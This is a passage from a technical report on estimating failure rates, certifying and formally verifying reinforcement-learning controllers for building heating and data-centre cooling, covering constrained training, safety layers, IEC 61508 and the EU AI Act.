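Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. For a hall with a limit of 32 °C, the tester might set levels at 26, 28, 30 and 32 °C. The first stage consists of 1,000 ordinary runs. Whenever a run reaches 26 °C, the tester saves the complete state of the simulator. The second stage starts 1,000 new runs from those saved states, with fresh random disturbances, and records how many reach 28 °C. The process continues up to the limit, and the estimate is the product of the shares:

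$$P(\text{failure}) = P(26)\;P(28 \mid 26)\;P(30 \mid 28)\;P(32 \mid 30)$$

If a tenth of the runs succeed at each stage, the estimated failure probability after 4,000 runs is 0.0001. With 4,000 ordinary runs, the tester would most likely see no failures.

Splitting needs a simulator that can save and restore the full state, including the controller's internal memory and any cold water in storage. It also needs randomness after the restart, because with a fixed weather file and no other disturbances, every copy of a saved state would run identically and add no information.

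The levels must also reflect how likely failure is. A hall at 28 °C with full cold-water storage is much safer than one at 28 °C with none. If the tester has only a few saved states and they all have full storage, the estimate could be far too low. The method works poorly for sudden failures, because a trip can take a hall from 24 °C to its limit within minutes, and reaching an earlier level doesn't make that trip more likely.

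#### Extreme-value fitting

Extreme-value fitting extrapolates from bad days to worse ones. The tester picks a high threshold *u* and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which daily peak temperatures exceed it:

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi\,y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly larger ones become rare. (At ξ = 0, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.) In theory, this distribution fits the largest values of many different random quantities if the threshold is high enough.

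Suppose 2% of days peak above 29 °C and σ is 0.8 K. The predicted frequency of a peak above 32 °C depends enormously on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Average time between days above 32 °C |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 140 years |
| 0 | 6 years |
| 0.2 | 2 years |

Collecting 50 days above the threshold would take about seven years, and the standard error of ξ would still be roughly 0.14, too large to reliably distinguish any of these three values from the others.

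The days above the threshold also need to be independent, so a tester should use only the highest peak from each heatwave. The fit also assumes that the same physical process continues beyond the data, which is harder to check. As with calibration, records from a cooling plant that never ran at full capacity don't show what happens when demand exceeds capacity. An extreme-value fit to those records would extend the mild behaviour below capacity into a range where the hall heats up without control. Such a fit is reasonable for slowly varying conditions such as outdoor temperature, but a poor choice for anything with a capacity limit, a trip or an interlock.

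### What rate is acceptable?

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure causes and how many buildings use the controller. At a rate of one dangerous failure per 10,000 building-years, a vendor with controllers in 10,000 buildings would have about one such failure a year.

#### The bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, covers electronic systems used to prevent harm. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range for the probability of a dangerous failure. This probability is per demand for safety functions that have to act no more than once a year, and per hour for those that act more often or continuously.

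| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The amounts of testing in the table come from applying the 3/*n* rule to the least demanding end of each band. The per-demand column would normally apply to a cut-out that stops the servers when a hall overheats, and the per-hour column to a system that continuously holds an isolation room's pressure. A rate of 1 in 10,000 per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, near the strict end of SIL 3.

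Engineers work out the level from the severity of the harm, how often people are exposed to it and what other protection exists; the standard does not assign one to each kind of building. Running 300 tests without a failure would not be enough to certify a piece of software at SIL 2. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes, so the standard relies heavily on prescribed development methods such as detailed specifications, reviews and structured testing. These methods suit a learned policy badly because no part of the neural network corresponds to a particular written requirement. The software part of the 2010 edition advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

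More recent guidance is less restrictive but not very specific. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function. A learned policy that decides when to reverse a smoke fan would be in the most demanding group, while one that chooses chilled-water setpoints and is properly separated from the safety equipment would be in the least demanding. The report also distinguishes between AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods exist yet. It is advisory and gives no failure rates of its own for learned controllers. ISO and IEC have been working on a more detailed specification, TS 22440.

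Separating the learned controller from the safety function greatly reduces the testing needed. If the controller endangers the hall *r* times a year and an independent cut-out fails on a fraction *q* of demands, harm occurs about *rq* times a year. With a cut-out at the limit of SIL 2 (*q* = 0.01), a target of 1 in 10,000 per year allows the learned controller one dangerous excursion per 100 years. Showing that takes about 300 building-years without such an excursion, instead of 30,000. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the cut-out doesn't share a sensor, a power supply or a network with the controller. A cut-out also does little for an isolation room, where harm can begin before it acts.

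#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those requirements and changed which systems they cover. A building system can qualify as high-risk in either of two ways.

One way an AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act is through product law. This applies if the system is a product listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists lifts among these products. The requirements apply from 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already provides equal protection, which could reduce the duties for lifts.

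The other route is Annex III, which includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its requirements apply from 2 December 2027. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for the product route. The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

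The 2026 regulation exempts machinery from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A learned controller that performs a safety function for fans or chillers would probably fall under these requirements.

Most learned HVAC controllers will probably fall outside the high-risk category because their purpose is to save energy. Under the amended Act, AI used solely for performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules just by calling a controller an energy optimiser if, for example, it can turn off the cooling in a ward full of frail patients.

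The Commission's guidance leaves such cases unclear. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not AI that optimises a network or predicts its load. It gives no example about cooling. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, the Annex III route applies only if the operator is officially designated a "critical entity". The same controller could therefore be high-risk in one data centre and not in another. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and predate the final wording of the exception, which the Union adopted in July.

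For the systems in this report's first table, a cautious reading gives the following:

| Use of a learned controller | Probable status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safe movement of a lift car | High-risk, if it is a safety component | 2 August 2028 |
| Choosing which lift answers a call | Not high-risk, unless a fault could endanger people | 2 August 2028 if it is |
| Fire-alarm control in a designated cloud centre | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
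| Cooling setpoints in a designated data centre | Unclear; depends on whether a failure would endanger health and safety | 2 December 2027 if it is |
| Isolation-room ventilation, laboratory exhaust or smoke fans | Not on the Annex III infrastructure list; possibly covered as machinery | 2 August 2028 if covered |
| Ordinary office or home HVAC | Generally not high-risk | None |

Systems on the market before the relevant date need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This raises the question of whether retraining a learned controller counts as a significant design change. The wiring and the software around the policy may stay the same, but the retrained policy can behave differently in an emergency.

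Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate. A provider that chooses a threshold of 1% per heatwave would need about 300 independent heatwaves without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the controller meets it. The provider would also have to justify to an assessor why 1% is acceptable.

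## Do trained-in limits and safety layers prevent violations?

Developers try to prevent violations by including a limit in training, so that the policy learns to stay within it, or by adding a safety layer that checks each action before it reaches the equipment. Both methods greatly reduced violations in published simulations. But a policy trained with a "hard" limit can still violate it, and a safety layer can fail in the emergency it was built to handle.

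### Three ways to train with a limit

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward, as Wong and colleagues did in their chiller plant:

$$r_k = -\ell_k - w\,c_k$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the energy used in step *k*, $c_k$ is how many degrees the temperature is outside its limits, and *w* is a fixed weight. A policy trained on this reward breaks the limits whenever doing so saves enough energy. If *w* is very small, the best policy is to leave the heating off. Liebeskind and colleagues found this at the lowest weights they tried in a simulated house. The total violation was 2,390 K h over two weeks, an average of about 7 K outside the limits.

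Constrained RL keeps energy and violations separate. The developer states how much violation is acceptable on average, and the policy saves as much energy as it can within that budget:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k(-\ell_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma_c^k\, c_k\Big] \le d$$

The usual way to solve this is to replace the fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which the training algorithm adjusts as it goes:

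$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le \lambda_{\max}$$

$\hat J_c$ is the current estimate of the expected violation, and η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the budget *d* is 5, λ is 1 and η is 0.1. If the estimate is 8, λ rises to 1.3 and violations are penalized more heavily in the next round of training. If the estimate then falls to 4, λ drops to 1.2. The developer no longer has to guess a weight, but the limit now applies only to the average violation.

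The third method limits CVaR instead of the ordinary average. In Yang's dissertation, the multiplier rises while CVaR is above the budget, so the algorithm must estimate the whole distribution of future violations. One version uses the bell-curve shortcut described in the second section. The other trains a neural network to return any requested quantile and averages several from the tail. Yang found that the quantile version was more cautious and controlled risk better in the more complex tasks, which involved simulated robots. McCarthy and colleagues tested this method on buildings in CityLearn, where it brought the worst 5% of months under the limit but greatly reduced the reward.

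All three methods affect the policy only during training. Afterwards, the policy is a fixed function from sensor readings to actions, and nothing in it checks the limit.

#### What a limit on the average allows

Suppose a home is allowed an average of 5 K h of violation per week. A policy that causes no violation in 95% of weeks and 100 K h in the other 5% averages 5 K h, so it meets the constraint and the multiplier stops rising. But in one week out of 20, the home is, for example, 4 K too cold for 25 hours.

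Because a violation can't be negative, an average of at most *d* does limit how often a total of *x* or more can occur. A CVaR constraint on the worst fraction α of weeks gives a tighter bound, for any *x* above *d*:

$$\text{average limit: } P(C \ge x) \le \frac{d}{x} \qquad\qquad \text{CVaR limit: } P(C \ge x) \le \frac{\alpha\, d}{x}$$

With *d* = 5 K h and α = 5%, the average limit allows a week of 100 K h up to once in 20 weeks, while the CVaR limit allows one up to once in 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. Yang notes that lowering the average limit is a poor substitute for the CVaR limit, because it's hard to know how far to lower it to control the worst cases.

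Both bounds hold only for the mix of conditions in training. If a heatwave that causes 1,000 K h appears in one training episode in 1,000, it adds just 1 K h to the average.

Setting the budget to zero seems to solve the problem, because a quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is practically always zero.

### A test of hard limits on a heat pump

Liebeskind and colleagues trained controllers with a budget of zero. They used a BOPTEST model of a 192-square-metre house in Brussels that has a 15 kW heat pump for underfloor heating and no cooling. Every 15 minutes, the controller sets how hard the compressor works. The permitted temperature band is narrow when the family is at home and wider when they are out. For each training episode, the researchers drew both widths at random and shifted the times when the band changes by up to an hour.

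They compared MPC with two standard RL algorithms, SAC and DDPG. Each had a soft version with a fixed penalty, at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. The hard version of MPC used a weight of 1,000. In theory, once the weight is high enough, MPC keeps its plan inside the limits whenever the model allows it. The hard versions of the learners used a Lagrange multiplier with a budget of zero and a cap of 100. The researchers also trained both learners with a fixed weight of 100, to match the cap.

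They trained each learner with five random seeds. Ten two-week periods, each after a one-week warm-up, were set apart from training. Five served for tuning and five for testing. Two of the test periods fell in summer, when the house needs almost no heating, so the results are averages over the other three:

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Total violation (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.06 |
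| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.47 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.06 ± 5.86 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.29 ± 6.55 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.80 ± 0.29 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.17 ± 0.39 |
| MPC, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.34 |
| SAC, hard limit | 2.81 | 7.49 ± 3.31 |
| DDPG, hard limit | 2.76 | 12.65 ± 6.02 |

(The ranges are standard deviations over the five seeds.)

Every controller with a hard limit violated it. Some violation was unavoidable because the plant couldn't always bring the temperature inside the band in time. With a violation budget of zero, any violation raises the multiplier and nothing can lower it, so it reached its cap of 100 in all ten training runs, five for each algorithm. In practice, the "hard" limit was a penalty with a weight of about 100, and the trained controller depended on the choice of cap.

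The fixed weight of 100 led to fewer violations than the multiplier did, and to much smaller differences between seeds. But the researchers tuned the two kinds of learner differently, so this doesn't show that fixed weights are better. For the constrained learners, which used the multiplier, they chose the settings that used the least energy among those with no more violation than the conventional controller. They tuned the fixed-weight learners on energy plus 100 times the violation, which favours low violation much more strongly.

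Compared with a weight of 2, the hard limit raised energy use by 7% for MPC, 33% for SAC and 30% for DDPG. For the whole house, each Kelvin-hour avoided took about 13 kWh with MPC, 25 kWh with SAC and 75 kWh with DDPG. The constrained learners used over 10% more energy than the conventional controller, while the constrained MPC used 8% less.

#### How much the experiment can show

All the new controllers in the table had far fewer violations than the conventional one, but part of that advantage came from forecasts. The conventional controller had no forecast of when the band would narrow, so it didn't heat the house in advance. About half of its violation (29.3 of 59.1 K h) fell in the two hours after a change in the band. A conventional controller with a timer that started the heating earlier would have been harder to beat.

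The forecasts were also exact. In a real house, a cold front can arrive six hours earlier than forecast, and a controller that had cut its margin to save energy would have little time to react. MPC had another advantage because the researchers fitted its model to the same simulated house it controlled. On two weeks of data not used for the fit, the model's typical error was only 0.25 K.

The results are totals, which don't distinguish a tiny, lasting violation from a short, severe one, as the second section showed. The training constraint also differs from the total in the table because it discounts future violations by 1% per step, so a violation a day ahead counts only 38% as much as one now.

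The study covers one house in one climate, with no equipment or sensor faults. It is good evidence that the weight matters more than the choice of algorithm in ordinary heating, and that safety testers shouldn't take reassurance from the word "hard" in a paper's title or method. Tetteh and Fleming's results on robot tasks also support this.

### Safety layers

A safety layer works while the controller is running, so it can stop a bad action that training failed to prevent. This is especially useful if a policy keeps learning in the real building, because a policy that learns from penalties has to experience violations before it can avoid them. Learning can also take years. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) cites an HVAC policy that needed 500,000 interactions to train, which would take about 14 years at 15 minutes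 each.

The layer may correct single actions, check a longer plan or hand control to another controller.

Action correction replaces a dangerous action with the nearest one that a model predicts to be safe:

$$a_k = \arg\min_{a}\; \lVert a - a_k^{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat T_{k+1}(a) \le T_{\max}$$

$\hat T_{k+1}(a)$ is the temperature that the model predicts for the next step. If the policy's action is already safe, it goes through unchanged.

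A predictive filter checks further ahead by simulating the policy's action and then searching for a backup plan. The plan must keep the building within its limits for the next several steps and leave it in a state that the fallback controller can hold. If the search succeeds, the filter applies the policy's action and stores the backup plan. If not, it follows the plan stored at the previous step. This takes more computing, but conditions in buildings change slowly enough to allow it. The MPC in the heat-pump study, which solves a similar problem, took about four seconds per step and never more than 6.3 seconds, with 15 minutes available.

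In a handover, the safety layer switches off the learned controller and a fallback controller takes over. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Google's field trials of commercial cooling combined a filter with a handover for moments when no available action was safe. Wang and colleagues object that a handover happens only after the system has entered an unsafe state. That is true if the switch happens at the limit, but an engineer can set it to happen earlier, by a margin that depends on how long the fallback needs to take effect.

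#### Action correction in data centres

Safari, Wang and colleagues' method for data-centre cooling, first trains a policy to imitate the conventional controller using that controller's logs. This gives the policy a reasonably safe starting point before it controls anything. The policy then continues to learn by trial and error while a layer corrects its actions.

The correction relies on conservation of energy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, assume that the hall settles to a steady temperature by the end of each control period, typically 15 minutes. The hot-zone temperature is then

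$$T_z = T_{\text{in}} + \frac{P}{\dot m\, c_p}$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ is the temperature of the supply air, *P* is the servers' power, $\dot m$ is the mass of air supplied per second and $c_p$ is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of air by one kelvin. Suppose the servers warm the air by 12 K and the limit is 32 °C. If the policy asks for supply air at 22 °C, the layer predicts 34 °C and lowers the request to 20 °C. It could also leave the supply air at 22 °C and raise the airflow by 20%, which would reduce the warming to 10 K. Which of these counts as the smallest change depends on how the designer scales temperature against airflow.

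Because the layer uses physics, it needs only data from safe operation. Wang and colleagues found that a neural network used instead needed training data from dangerously hot halls, which no operator would want to collect.

In EnergyPlus simulations of two kinds of cooling system in two climates, Safari used 18 to 26.6% less total power than conventional control and had 94.5 to 99% fewer violations than a policy trained with a penalty alone. The safety comparison is weak because the penalty-only policy broke the limit often, even with a cautious temperature setpoint. The remaining 1 to 5.5% of violations may still be too many for a real hall. The percentages also don't measure how hot the hall became.

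The basic version assumes that air in the hall is well mixed, so it would miss the overheating rack described in the section on simulators. An extended version uses airflow simulations (CFD) to compute typical temperature patterns in advance. The layer can then quickly estimate the temperature at each point in the hall as a weighted sum of these patterns. This version used 14% less power than a PID controller. It can protect a rack whose hot spot appears in the airflow simulations, but probably not one that overheats because someone later blocked a floor vent.

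Ullah and colleagues identify overly simple thermal models as a recurring weakness in research on safe RL for data centres. They also cite an evaluation that found leading methods still produce too many violations.

#### A limit relative to the old controller

Another kind of layer keeps the learned policy close to a controller that operators already trust. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, require that at every step *k* of every episode,

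$$J_k \le (1+\beta)\,J_k^{\text{old}} + k\,b$$

$J_k$ is the learned policy's total cost so far, and $J_k^{\text{old}}$ is what the old controller's total would have been. The parameters β and *b* set how much worse the learned policy may be. The cost could be kelvin-hours above a limit.

The old controller isn't running, so nobody can measure its cost. The method therefore calculates how far the policy can deviate from the old controller's action without breaking the limit, now or later. It moves any action outside this range to the nearest point inside it. Small deviations leave more room for larger ones later. To calculate the range, an engineer must supply upper bounds on how strongly actions and states affect the system and its costs. The old controller must also be stable enough that a small disturbance has a bounded effect on later states. The guarantee no longer holds if the bounds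 are too low, while bounds that are too high only make the method more cautious than necessary.

Yang and colleagues cited data-centre cooling as motivation for the method but tested it on scheduling computing jobs, using records of cloud demand and renewable electricity. The cost at each step rose with the amount of work waiting to be processed. Ordinary constrained RL met its average limit but broke the step-by-step limit in 27.5% of cases with β = 2 and 58.6% with β = 6. Policies with the correction never broke the step-by-step limit. Without any constraint, the worst total cost was about 5,016, compared with 35 for the old controller.

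The limit was generous, however. It allows the new policy's total cost to reach three times the old controller's with β = 2 and seven times with β = 6, plus the allowance *b* for each step. An operator would probably not accept three times as much overheating.

The allowance can also accumulate. Suppose the old controller never overheats the hall and *b* is 0.01 K h per 15-minute step. After ten quiet days, the formula permits 9.6 K h of violation, enough for nearly 10 K above the limit for an hour. Restarting the count every four hours would reduce the maximum to 0.16 K h. (Whether such guarantees can hold for a whole building is a question for formal verification.)

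### When the layer is wrong

A safety layer needs a model or a rule to distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones, and that model can fail in the same conditions as the policy. This is likely if the developer fitted the layer's model to the same logs as the training simulator. If those logs contain no heatwave, neither the policy nor the layer has any information about how the plant behaves in one.

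The steady-state equation, for example, assumes that the cooling units deliver air at the requested temperature. After a chiller trip, the layer can lower its request from 20 to 18 °C and predict a safe 30 °C in the hot zone while the real supply air keeps getting warmer. The equation also treats the servers' power as constant within a control period. If the power rises by 10% just after a decision, the servers warm the air by 13.2 K instead of 12 K, and a hall that the layer had set to exactly 32 °C reaches 33.2 °C. A margin of 2 K would cover this rise in power but not the chiller trip. Wang and colleagues dropped these simplifications when they simulated the halls.

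A safety layer can miss a violation if it uses the same sensors as the learned policy. If a shared temperature sensor reads 3 K too low, the policy provides too little cooling and the layer doesn't detect the problem. A separate sensor for the layer helps, as long as it is in the right place and doesn't depend on the same network as the policy's sensor.

A safety layer also corrects only the command, which the equipment may not carry out. In the isolation room from the section on test conditions, a layer could require the commanded exhaust flow to exceed the commanded supply flow by 80 cubic metres an hour. If the exhaust damper sticks, the commands would still meet this rule while air leaked into the corridor. To detect the failure, the layer would have to check the measured flow or pressure. This is an inference from how the equipment works, not a finding from tests of learned controllers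 in hospitals.

### When the layer is too late

Suppose the air in a data hall is at 25 °C when the chiller trips, and then warms by 1 °C a minute. The limit is 32 °C, and restarting the chiller takes 10 minutes. The air reaches the limit after seven minutes, so even if the safety layer orders the restart immediately, the air is at 35 °C before cooling returns. If the layer waits until the air reaches 30 °C, cooling returns five minutes later and the air reaches 40 °C.

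For a steady rise of *v* degrees a minute, the highest temperature at which the layer can still act in time is

$$T_{\text{switch}} = T_{\max} - v\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{restart}})$$

With immediate detection, this is 32 − 10 = 22 °C. If the layer runs only every five minutes, it may be as low as 17 °C. The hall was already at 25 °C when the trip happened, so no switching threshold could have prevented the violation.

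A safety layer that compared each predicted temperature with the 32 °C limit would have made no correction before the chiller tripped, because 25 °C is 7 K below the limit. To prevent this failure, the layer has to check at every step whether the fallback could still keep the hall below 32 °C if the chiller tripped now. It would then hold the hall at 22 °C or colder, giving up some of the energy savings the learned controller was meant to provide.

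The operator could gain time in other ways. A cold-water tank that lasts three minutes would be just enough, and so would an immediate 30% cut in server load if it slows the warming to 0.7 °C a minute. Neither leaves any margin, so a second chiller that is already running would be safer.

If the old controller kept the hall at 22 °C, the hall had this protection, although no one designed it. A learned controller that raises the temperature to 25 °C removes the protection, even if the old controller remains as the fallback.

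The handover can cause problems. A PID loop that has run in the background for hours without affecting the plant can overshoot when it takes over, because of the integral windup described in the first section. Control can also switch back and forth. If the fallback cools the hall to 24 °C and returns control to the policy, which lets the hall warm again, the chiller may start and stop many times a day. Requiring the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time prevents this.

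### Testing the policy and the layer together and apart

A test of the complete system shows how often it fails, but not whether the policy is safe on its own or relies on the safety layer to correct its actions. This matters because an operator may switch the layer off for maintenance, or a software update may disable it. A policy trained with the layer in place could then be especially dangerous, because its training never included the consequences of its worst actions.

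The tester should therefore run the same scenarios, with the same weather, faults and random seeds, in several arrangements. Running the policy alone shows how often it depends on the layer to stay within the limits. Running the fallback alone shows the scenarios in which handing over control could not prevent a violation. To test the layer, the tester can pair it with a deliberately bad policy. Yang and colleagues did this with an untrained, random policy, which earned a poor reward but never broke the limit. Random actions are a fairly mild test for slow equipment, because they tend to cancel out. A harder test uses the search methods from the section on finding failures to choose the most harmful actions that the layer lets through. The result remains useful after the policy is retrained, because it doesn't depend on that policy.

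Comparing the runs with and without the layer shows where the failures come from. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 fault scenarios both ways, and the policy alone breaks the limit in 80:

| | Layer did not act | Layer acted |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone breaks the limit (80 runs) | 2 runs, both failures | 78 runs, 3 failures |
| Policy alone stays within it (920 runs) | 720 runs, no failures | 200 runs, 3 failures |

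The complete system fails in eight runs, so the layer reduces failures by 90%. But the total doesn't show that the eight failures need different repairs. In two runs the layer never acted, perhaps because it shared a faulty sensor with the policy. In three it acted too late. In the last three the policy alone would have been safe and the layer caused the failure, for instance by stopping a chiller that then took ten minutes to restart.

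The table also shows why multiplying the policy's failure rate by the layer's can be misleading. Suppose separate tests had found that the layer misses or mishandles 1% of dangerous actions. The tester would then expect about one failure in the 80 dangerous runs. There were five, or 6%, because the policy fails in the conditions that are also hardest for the layer. The tester therefore has to measure the layer's failure rate on the dangerous runs.

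For each intervention, the log should record the policy's proposed action, the action the equipment received, the reason, the duration, and both the true and measured temperatures. It should count small corrections separately from handovers, because adjusting a setpoint by 0.1 °C twenty times a day is very different from twenty emergency handovers.

A low count of interventions can mean that the policy is excellent or that the safety layer is disconnected. The tester can check that the layer works by deliberately sending it a forbidden action and confirming that the equipment doesn't receive it. If the learned controller spends half the summer in fallback, the old controller is running the building for that time, so any energy savings should be reported along with the fraction of time spent in fallback.

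Interventions are also much more frequent than violations, so they give an earlier warning. If interventions rise from two a month to ten after a software update, the operator has reason to investigate even if the temperature has never passed its limit.

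## Can a learned controller be proved safe?

A mathematical proof can cover every case in a stated range, including scenarios that nobody tested. There are two different things to prove about a learned controller.

One kind of safety proof covers the policy alone and shows that its command stays within stated bounds for every sensor reading in some range. Another covers the policy and the building together and shows that, from any starting temperature in some range, the building stays within its limits as the two interact over time. Occupants need the second kind, which is much harder to prove.

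*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise verification, which checks one step at a time, from multi-step verification, which checks a sequence of steps. It warns that a policy can pass every single-step check and still break a limit as small errors build up. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy always runs the heating at 40% or more when a room is below 18 °C. If the room needs 60% on a cold night, the policy can obey that rule at every step while the room keeps getting colder.

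### Proofs about commands

For a neural network *f*, a set *X* of possible readings and a set *Y* of forbidden commands, the first claim is

$$f(x) \notin Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) checks a small thermostat in this way. A network with two hidden layers of ten neurons turns a heater on and off to keep a room between 17 and 23 °C. If the heater is on and the room is at 22 to 23 °C, the network should turn the heater off. The verifier calculated every output the network could produce for temperatures in that range and found some that left the heater on. It also identified which readings caused the error.

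This kind of check needs no model of the building, but it gets harder as the network grows. In a common type of network, each neuron either switches off or passes its input on. The number of possible on/off patterns is up to about a million for 20 such neurons and 10⁷⁷ for 256. Marzari and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard. In practice, this means that the worst-case computing time of every known exact method grows exponentially with the size of the network.

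Faster tools calculate a set that contains every output the policy can produce and may also contain others. If none of the outputs in this set are forbidden, the proof is complete. If some are, the policy may still be safe, so the tool splits the range of readings into smaller ranges and tries again.

### Following one room through time

Reachability analysis extends this calculation to the building. It starts with a range of temperatures and computes a range guaranteed to contain every temperature the room can reach next, then repeats the process.

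Take a room that must stay between 18 and 22 °C, with a policy that acts every 15 minutes. In each step the room loses a tenth of its temperature difference from outdoors, and full heating adds 4 K:

$$T_{k+1} = 0.9\,T_k + 0.1\,T_{\text{out}} + 4u_k, \qquad u_k = 0.5 - 0.125\,(T_k - 20)$$

The second equation stands in for a trained network. It sets the heater to half power at 20 °C and to less when the room is warmer. The outdoor temperature can be anything from −1 to 1 °C, and the room starts between 19 and 21 °C.

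1. Bound the action. Between 19 and 21 °C, the policy heats at 37.5 to 62.5% of full power, which adds 1.5 to 2.5 K.
2. Bound the next temperature. The lowest value combines the coldest room, the coldest air and the weakest heating, 0.9 × 19 − 0.1 + 1.5 = 18.5 °C. The highest is 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 + 2.5 = 21.5 °C.
3. Start again from 18.5 to 21.5 °C.

| Step | Heat added | Simple bounds | Exact range |
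|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 19.0 to 21.0 °C | 19.0 to 21.0 °C |
| 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 K | 18.5 to 21.5 °C | 19.5 to 20.5 °C |
| 2 | 1.25 to 2.75 K | 17.8 to 22.2 °C | 19.7 to 20.3 °C |
| 3 | 0.9 to 3.1 K | 16.8 to 23.2 °C | 19.8 to 20.2 °C |

The simple bounds cross both limits after two steps, so they can't prove the room safe, although its temperature is settling towards 20 °C. This happens because the lower bound pairs a room at 19 °C with heating that the policy would set only at 21 °C. Substituting the policy's equation into the room's equation removes this impossible pair and gives $T_{k+1} = 0.4\,T_k + 12 + 0.1\,T_{\text{out}}$, which produces the last column.

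The exact range also gives a proof that holds for any number of steps. Every start between 19 and 21 °C leads to a temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 °C at the next step. This is inside the starting range, so the temperature stays between 19 and 21 °C at every later step. Control engineers call a starting range with this property invariant.

A neural network cannot be substituted neatly into an equation, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, approximate it with a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the approximation error. This preserves how the controller's action depends on temperature. Their tool also bounds the system's state between control steps. They report that it was faster and gave tighter bounds than six other tools on systems with up to 12 state variables.

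Splitting the starting range helps too. Cutting 19 to 21 °C into ten slices and applying the simple bounds to each gives 19.4 to 20.6 °C after one step, close to the exact answer. But a policy with 84 inputs, each cut into ten slices, would need 10⁸⁴ calculations.

### The 2024 decision-tree study

In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) avoided having to verify a neural network by replacing the policy with something easier to check. They started from a controller that used a learned model of the building and a random search to choose heating and cooling setpoints. At one moment on a simulated day with fixed weather, this controller's chances of choosing heating setpoints of 15 °C and 22 °C were each above 10%.

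The researchers ran the search many times on each input, kept the most frequent setpoint, and fitted a decision tree to the results. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the room is below 19.5 °C, and ends in a "leaf" with a fixed setpoint. The tree's six inputs were the room temperature, four weather measurements and the number of people. Each leaf covers a range of values for each input, so a program can go through every leaf, of which there were 599 for Pittsburgh and 1,646 for Tucson.

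The word "verified" then covers three properties, with very different support:

| Property | Check | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the room is too warm, the setpoint is below its temperature | Proof, leaf by leaf | No corrections | No corrections |
| If the room is too cold, the setpoint is above its temperature | Proof, leaf by leaf | No corrections | 88 leaves corrected |
| If the room is in range, it stays in range | Estimate from random samples | 94.6% | 95.1% |

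The two proofs cover only the direction of the command, so a room at 14 °C with a heating setpoint of 15 °C would pass. The printed algorithm checks only leaves whose whole box lies outside the comfort range, so it could skip a leaf that covers 19 to 21 °C when the lower limit is 20 °C. Testers should use the broader check described in the accompanying text.

There is no proof that a room already in range will stay there, only an estimate from the learned thermal model, in which about one sample in 20 left the range at the next 15-minute step. An and colleagues argue that checking one step ahead is equivalent to checking further, because every path out of the range has a last safe state that the check would catch. This is true for deciding whether any failure exists, but not for estimating its probability. Suppose a room passes through ten safe states and then overheats. A one-step check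 flags only the last of the ten and gives a safety estimate of 90%, although all ten lead to overheating within ten steps.

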